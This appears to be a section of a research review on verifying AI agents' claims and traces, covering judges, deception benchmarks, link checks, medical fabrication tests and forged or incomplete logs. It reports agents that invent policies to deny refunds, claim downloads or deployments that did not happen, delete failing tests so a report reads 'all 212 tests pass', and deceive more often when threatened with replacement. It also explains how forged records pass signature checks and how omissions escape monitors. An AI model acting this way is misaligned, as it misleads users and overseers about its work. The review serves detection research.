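A judge can read a trace correctly and still combine the facts badly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) separates reading the trace from combining the facts. A language model breaks the task into small factual questions and answers them from the trace, while ordinary code reads any values already in a structured format. The system then writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for programs that a computer can prove correct, and a logic solver works out the verdict.

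One of their examples is a trip to Paris with an $800 budget and a rule that the hotel booking must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the trip because the hotel booking starts a day early. A judge asked for one overall verdict could easily miss the date mismatch.

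Zhou and colleagues tested the method on transcripts from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven.

| Test set | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated results and other deception | 60.8–71.3% | 70.2–80.2% | 89.6–96.9% |
| Unsafe actions | 52.5–72.2% | 58.6–72.0% | 71.8–84.1% |
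| Broken user requirements | 59.3–74.4% | 62.1–76.2% | 64.2–82.1% |

The gain is largest on deception, where FormalJudge also helped small judges. A judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion parameters.

The choice of small questions probably explains much of the gap of 15 points or more over Python, because it specifies what the judge should check, much as the error categories did for FaithDetector. Zhou and colleagues credit the formal proofs, but these are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Once the facts of one transcript are fixed, a short Python script can test whether 15 March comes before 16 March as reliably as a solver can.

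The accuracy figures also depend on labels from a panel of three leading models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The panel read each transcript three times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth, so any mistake that a method shared with the panel was scored as correct. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chose the wrong questions or misread the transcript, and the solver cannot correct a fact that the model got wrong.

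### Fixing the truth in advance

Researchers can avoid this dependence by deciding what is true before the agent starts. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, built 1,532 pairs of tasks this way. In a typical task, a tool reports that a requested file does not exist, and the researchers check whether the agent claims to have downloaded it. The agent has access to the relevant facts, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for a false claim. The two versions of each task differ only in whether the agent has a reason to deceive, such as a reward or a threat of replacement. In the tool tasks, adding such a reason raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception from 2.2% to 36.8%.

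A judge, Claude Fable 5, compared each agent's behaviour with the known facts. On 100 sampled cases, it agreed with the combined verdict of five human annotators 97% of the time (95% interval about 91% to 99%). Most disagreements were over cases where an agent left out information without saying anything false.

This is much better agreement than the rule and the judge reached in the AgentLTL test, though the two figures are hard to compare without a kappa for DecepEval. The task was also easier, because the judge and the annotators could start from the facts and only had to decide whether the agent had misrepresented them. An auditor with a stored transcript often has to establish the facts first, and the 97% does not cover that step.

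*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) adds a check on the judge itself. Its test, KnownLieBench, puts 18 models in the role of a customer-service agent whose company would profit from denying customers something they are owed. Several safeguards stand between a conversation and a recorded lie:

- Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A case counts only if the answer is right.
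- The judge, GPT-5.1, has to quote the false claim exactly, and a program looks for the quotation among the agent's lines. If it finds no match, no lie counts.
- The program reads the outcome, such as whether the customer got the refund, from the state of the simulated system, so an agent can't earn credit for a refund by announcing one.

Quotation matching rules out invented findings like Gemini's "telepathic squirrel", but the judge still decides whether the quoted sentence is false by comparing it with the written policy and the customer's record. On 60 items that two people had labelled, the judge's kappa with the human verdict was 0.815, and the people rejected 9.3% of the lies it reported. Matching can also lower recall, because a real lie isn't counted if the judge paraphrases it instead of quoting it. The researchers saw a similar loss when they tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge,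 because some of its answers were in the wrong format and the program scored those as "no lie".

Many of the lies were fluent fabrications. In seven of the eight areas of business, 82% to 96% of the lies involved a false policy, such as an invented rule about opened packages. An auditor can expose such a rule by comparing it with the written policy.

But the neutral question covers only what the customer is owed, so if the agent invents a fee or a deadline, there is no evidence that the model knew the claim was false. Among 15 models with stored conversations, the rate of lying without any instruction to lie was 21.9%. Counting only conversations in which the agent never mentioned the option the customer was owed lowered the rate to 14.7%. When the models had no incentive to make false claims, they did so at most 2.1% of the time, which makes it less likely that most of the cases excluded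 by the stricter count were ordinary mistakes.

### Links that work and links that support

Claims about the outside world have to be checked against outside records, and the simplest such check is whether a cited web address exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested every address cited by any of the ten models they tested. If a page did not load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed and the link had gone stale. If there was no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated.

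Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited failed to load, and 3% to 13% also had no saved copy. A Google research agent, which cited an average of 113 addresses per question, had the highest rates.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds but acknowledge that the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated, so the rates could be too high. The check can't classify some other links because the site blocks automated visitors or charges for access. In one test, it returned "unknown" for 20% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers opened a sample of unknown links from several models in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

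A link check doesn't test whether the page supports the claim. If a model invents a statistic and cites the home page of a real health agency, the link passes. This matters most when the model can use the checker itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its share of dead links from 4.9% to 0.8% when it had access to the checker. Some of the replacements may have been better sources, but a live page on a loosely related subject would also have passed.

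### The right passage and the wrong one

A checker has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim, and the result depends heavily on having the right source. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 646 pairs of medical answers, all written by a language model. In most pairs, the two answers are nearly identical except for one altered fact. For example, one answer says a study found increased mortality in patients "with" head injuries, and the false version says "without".

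Surface markers are almost useless on MedFabric because its true and false answers are written in the same style. Classifiers that used only surface features were 31% to 56% accurate on it, compared with 80% to 88% on an older dataset in which people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones.

Kwok and colleagues then gave two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, different evidence. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers. Random guessing scores about 50, and always naming the same class scores 33.

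| Evidence given to the checker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 57–60 |
| The correct passage, supplied or found by search | 68–91 |
| A wrong passage | as low as about 35 |

Detection looks much easier in a test that supplies the correct passage than it is when the checker has to find the passage itself. Models did worse with the wrong passage than with none, because they relied on it. Some changes were hard to detect even with the right evidence. One detector caught 76.5% of altered numbers but only 58.8% of single-word negations, which leave all the names and figures in place.

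Two features of the test may make it harder than one with ordinary fabrications. The researchers kept only false answers that a judge model had wrongly preferred to the true ones, and experts who reviewed a sample confirmed 86% of the supposed fabrications as factual errors. The rest were additions that the source did not support. The effect of the evidence is harder to dismiss, because the answers were the same in every condition and the same decline appeared on a second dataset.

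Kwok and colleagues also tried letting the checker abstain. They mixed correct and wrong passages in equal numbers and skipped any case whose passage shared few words with the question. Macro F1 on the remaining cases rose from 61 to 74, and 99% of those cases had the correct passage. Since only half of all the passages were correct, the checker must have skipped about half the cases or more.

The wrong passages were also easy to recognise, because their average similarity to the question was 0.03, against 0.37 for the correct ones. In an audit, the wrong record may look almost the same as the right one. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but it was from an older version of the code. That record would pass a word-overlap test, and only the version number shows that it is the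 wrong evidence.

### What the record leaves out

A trace can be incomplete even when every line in it is true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent writes the record. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. An honest agent that reported its first attempt would get the verdict "no record" and might appear to be lying.

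Digital signatures don't show that a record was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made one program write false records and seal them with a chain of codes that would reveal any later change. All 28 false records passed the seal's test because nobody had altered them since. Careful reading helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the records in which the researchers had changed one item and 5% of the unchanged ones. Human readers flagged 37% of the changed records and 10% of the unchanged ones.

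A second record, kept outside the agent's software, made a much larger difference. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between that software and the model, and a program that compared the two records found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Even two records cover only what passes through the logged points. If a model works out a number in prose, as in one version of AtmosCoder-Bench, there is no tool call to compare it with.

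Omissions are difficult for a different reason. The procedure starts from a claim, so it has nothing to check when an agent doesn't mention a failed test. The receipt system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* can list every call that a report leaves out, but a long task may involve hundreds of calls, and even a good summary omits most of them. Someone still has to decide which omissions would mislead the reader. Zhou and colleagues found simple omissions harder to detect than elaborate fabrications, which left more evidence.

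A true statement can also mislead. Suppose the project had 215 tests, three of them failed, and the agent deleted those three before running the rest. "All 212 tests pass" is then accurate, and the trace supports it. To detect the deletion, the checker would have to compare the test files before and after the work, but verifying the sentence doesn't require that comparison.

A trace can show what information an agent had received, but a contradiction between the trace and a claim does not settle whether the agent lied. In *AgentSWE*, Qwen3.6 described its web-research program as complete and validated, with all citations working, one round after it had received feedback that no citations matched. The feedback makes an honest mistake less likely, though the model may have failed to take it into account. The neutral question in KnownLieBench provides stronger evidence, because the model states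 the truth shortly before denying it. However, its answer shows what it could say before the conversation, and an auditor still has to infer what it believed when it made the false claim.
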